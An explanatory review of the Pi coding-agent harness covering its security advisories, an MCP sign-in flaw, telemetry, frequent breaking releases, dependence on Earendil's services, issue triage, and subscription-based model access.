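These advisories describe what an attacker could have done and don't report any actual attacks. Earendil generally doesn't count prompt injection, the lack of a built-in sandbox or the behaviour of installed extensions as security bugs, so the most likely causes of harm would never appear on the list. A short list therefore doesn't show that Pi is safe to run unprotected.

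### The MCP sign-in flaw

Built-in MCP support brought new problems. When a user signs in to an MCP server, the server sends Pi the address of a web page to open. Before version 1.5.0, released on 2 November 2026, Pi didn't check that it was a web address. A malicious server could send an address for a local file or another program on the computer, and Pi would pass it to the operating system to open. Pi now accepts only ordinary web addresses.

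This attack required the user to start signing in to a malicious server, and the damage would have depended on which programs were installed. According to Releasebot, Earendil had already fixed two related faults. Version 1.0.0 started rejecting sign-in replies that named the wrong authorization server, and 1.2.0 fixed a case in which Pi accepted a reply it could not check. New sign-in systems commonly need such fixes, but they are a good reason to connect only to MCP servers run by people the user trusts.

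### Telemetry and analytics

Until late November, Pi notified Earendil of new installations and updates unless the user turned off a setting. Pi's *Settings Reference* describes these reports as anonymous. The same setting controlled whether Pi identified itself to certain model providers.

Version 1.7.0, released on 27 November, removed the reports and their setting and environment variable. Users of older versions can turn the reports off or update.

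Analytics is a separate feature and is off by default. Pi asks about it during first-time setup, which was still experimental in October. Version 1.6.1 reduced that setup to this one question, and 1.7.0 did not remove it. According to an unofficial copy of Pi's documentation, turning analytics on creates a tracking identifier, so it is less anonymous than the old installation reports. Update checks are also separate and still contact Earendil's website.

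### Seven breaking releases in eight weeks

In its 1.0 announcement, Earendil called Pi "a stable piece of software that people and businesses can depend on". Many programmers would read that description and the number 1.0 as a promise about compatibility. Under semantic versioning, a common convention for version numbers, developers may change anything before 1.0. After that, they may break compatibility only when they raise the first number (matklad, 2023, *Three-State Stability*).

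Pi doesn't follow this rule. By 27 November, Earendil had published 14 releases after 1.0.0, and seven of them listed breaking changes. Under semantic versioning, Pi would have reached version 8. The table uses Pi's changelog for versions up to 1.6.0 and Releasebot's copy of the release notes for the last two.

| Version | Breaking change | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.3, by 5 October | The Azure model provider has a new name | Azure users, who must edit their settings or sign in again |
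| 1.2.0, 12 October | Stricter checks on themes; changes to when extension code runs and to one command's output | Authors of themes, extensions and scripts |
| 1.5.0, 2 November | A new library checks the arguments of tool calls | Extension authors who used special features of the old one |
| 1.5.1, 9 November | Changes to a search function and to requests without tools | Developers who search remote machines; some users of older LiteLLM versions |
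| 1.6.0, 20 November | Extensions may no longer change displayed text in place | Authors of extensions with their own display |
| 1.6.1, 25 November | Four settings for notices replace one | Developers whose code used the old setting |
| 1.7.0, 27 November | Telemetry and its setting are gone | Developers whose code used that setting |

Someone using Pi with its default tools and no extensions would hardly notice most of these. Earendil also softened some of them. For example, Pi automatically converts the old notice setting, and extensions with the old search function still compile.

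Updates affect people with extensions more, and Earendil encourages everyone to have some. Many users will have asked Pi to write an extension and never read the code, so they can't easily tell whether a line in the changelog concerns them. Since 1.6.0, for example, Pi reuses the same list of displayed lines until something changes, so an extension that adds a line to that list could add it again at every redraw. The user would see repeated lines with no obvious connection to the update. Having Pi compare its extensions with the changelog before updating would catch many such problems.

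Some changes that aren't on the official list can also break existing setups. In 1.3.0, anyone using a custom address for Kimi's coding service had to add "/v1" to it. In 1.6.0, the search pattern `src/*.ts` stopped matching files in `pkg/src`. matklad notes that small breaking changes often slip into software that people already treat as stable.

Earendil didn't define "stable" in the announcement or say which parts of Pi would remain compatible. According to Dave, the instructions for coding agents working on Pi before 1.0 included the rule "Do not preserve backward compatibility unless the user explicitly asks for it". This keeps the code small, because developers don't have to maintain old ways of doing things alongside new ones, but everyone who builds on Pi has to update their own code when a change breaks it.

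Pi changes less often than Claude Code, whose frequent updates annoyed Zechner, but it has had a new release about every four days since 1.0. Version 1.5.0 changed Pi's system prompt, with only the note "Tightened system prompt", and both 1.5.0 and 1.6.0 changed the default OpenAI model. Users who want consistent behaviour can choose their model explicitly and supply their own system prompt.

A company can avoid surprises by staying on one version and testing the next before it updates, but this also delays security fixes. The MCP sign-in fix came in 1.5.0 together with a breaking change, and the changelog lists no release between 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 with only the fix. Pi can fairly be called stable for one person at a terminal, but developers who build on its internal functions can expect to repair their code regularly.

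### What a fork could not take along

The MIT licence would let others keep developing Pi if Earendil closed or changed direction, but it doesn't cover the services Earendil runs for Pi. Pi gets its model lists for many providers from Earendil's website, which also hosts the installer and the update check. Since 1.5.0, Pi also identifies itself to many MCP servers with a document on that website. A group that forked Pi would have to replace these services, which a company could manage but would be a burden for a few volunteers.

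Earendil can also influence which providers people choose. Since version 1.5.1, the login list has started with two "preferred partners", Radius and OpenRouter, followed by the rest in alphabetical order. The partners have a star, and their rows glow or shimmer when selected. Radius is Earendil's own gateway, so this is advertising, though it is mild and clearly marked, and users can still choose any other provider. But a newcomer who picks the first entry will send their requests through Earendil's service, perhaps without comparing prices.

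### Getting a bug fixed

Pi automatically closes every issue and pull request from a new contributor. Maintainers review the closed ones each working day and reopen those they consider worthwhile. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher explains that too many reports come from agents and contain confident but wrong diagnoses. These diagnoses are especially harmful because the maintainers give the reports to Pi, which then follows the wrong diagnosis.

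He counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders over 90 days. Pi closed 2,504 of them automatically, or about 80%. The maintainers reopened 17% of those, and the figure rises to 26% if it includes issues they fixed without reopening. Of the 714 pull requests that Pi closed automatically, they merged 60, about 8%.

Pi's maintainers ask contributors for a report in their own words that fits on one screen. A maintainer can then approve the contributor to submit future issues, or both issues and code. Some reports get no reply, and maintainers may not review those sent from Friday to Sunday. Anyone who ignores the contribution rules twice risks a permanent block.

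This is a reasonable defence against a flood of bad reports, and Pi's release notes still credit many fixes to people outside the company. But a business's urgent bug report may sit closed for days. A business that relies on Pi should have someone who can fix its own copy, and should try to get that person approved before an emergency.

### Subscriptions and model providers

Pi can use a Claude or ChatGPT subscription instead of an API key, for which the provider charges by the token. A subscription can be much cheaper for heavy use, but the provider decides whether it covers work in a third-party harness like Pi. By default, Pi warns people who sign in with an Anthropic subscription that they may have to pay for extra usage on top of the monthly price.

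This kind of access also depends on technical details that the provider controls. Version 1.5.2 fixed a bug that made Pi's requests under an Anthropic sign-in report an outdated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, so Pi evidently sends a Claude Code version number with those requests. If Anthropic changed what it accepts, Pi might stop working with these subscriptions until Earendil adapted it. Pi also offered ChatGPT subscribers two models that always failed, until Earendil fixed this in 1.4.0.

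An API key is a safer basis for a business than a subscription, because the price per token is public and the key is meant for use in other software. Users should read the provider's current terms before relying on a subscription, since a successful sign-in doesn't mean the provider allows or covers the use.

Providers also retire models, however the user pays. Before version 1.6.0, Pi could resume an old session with a different model if the original no longer existed, sometimes without telling the user. It now always reports the switch. A user who loses access to one provider can still continue the same session with another.
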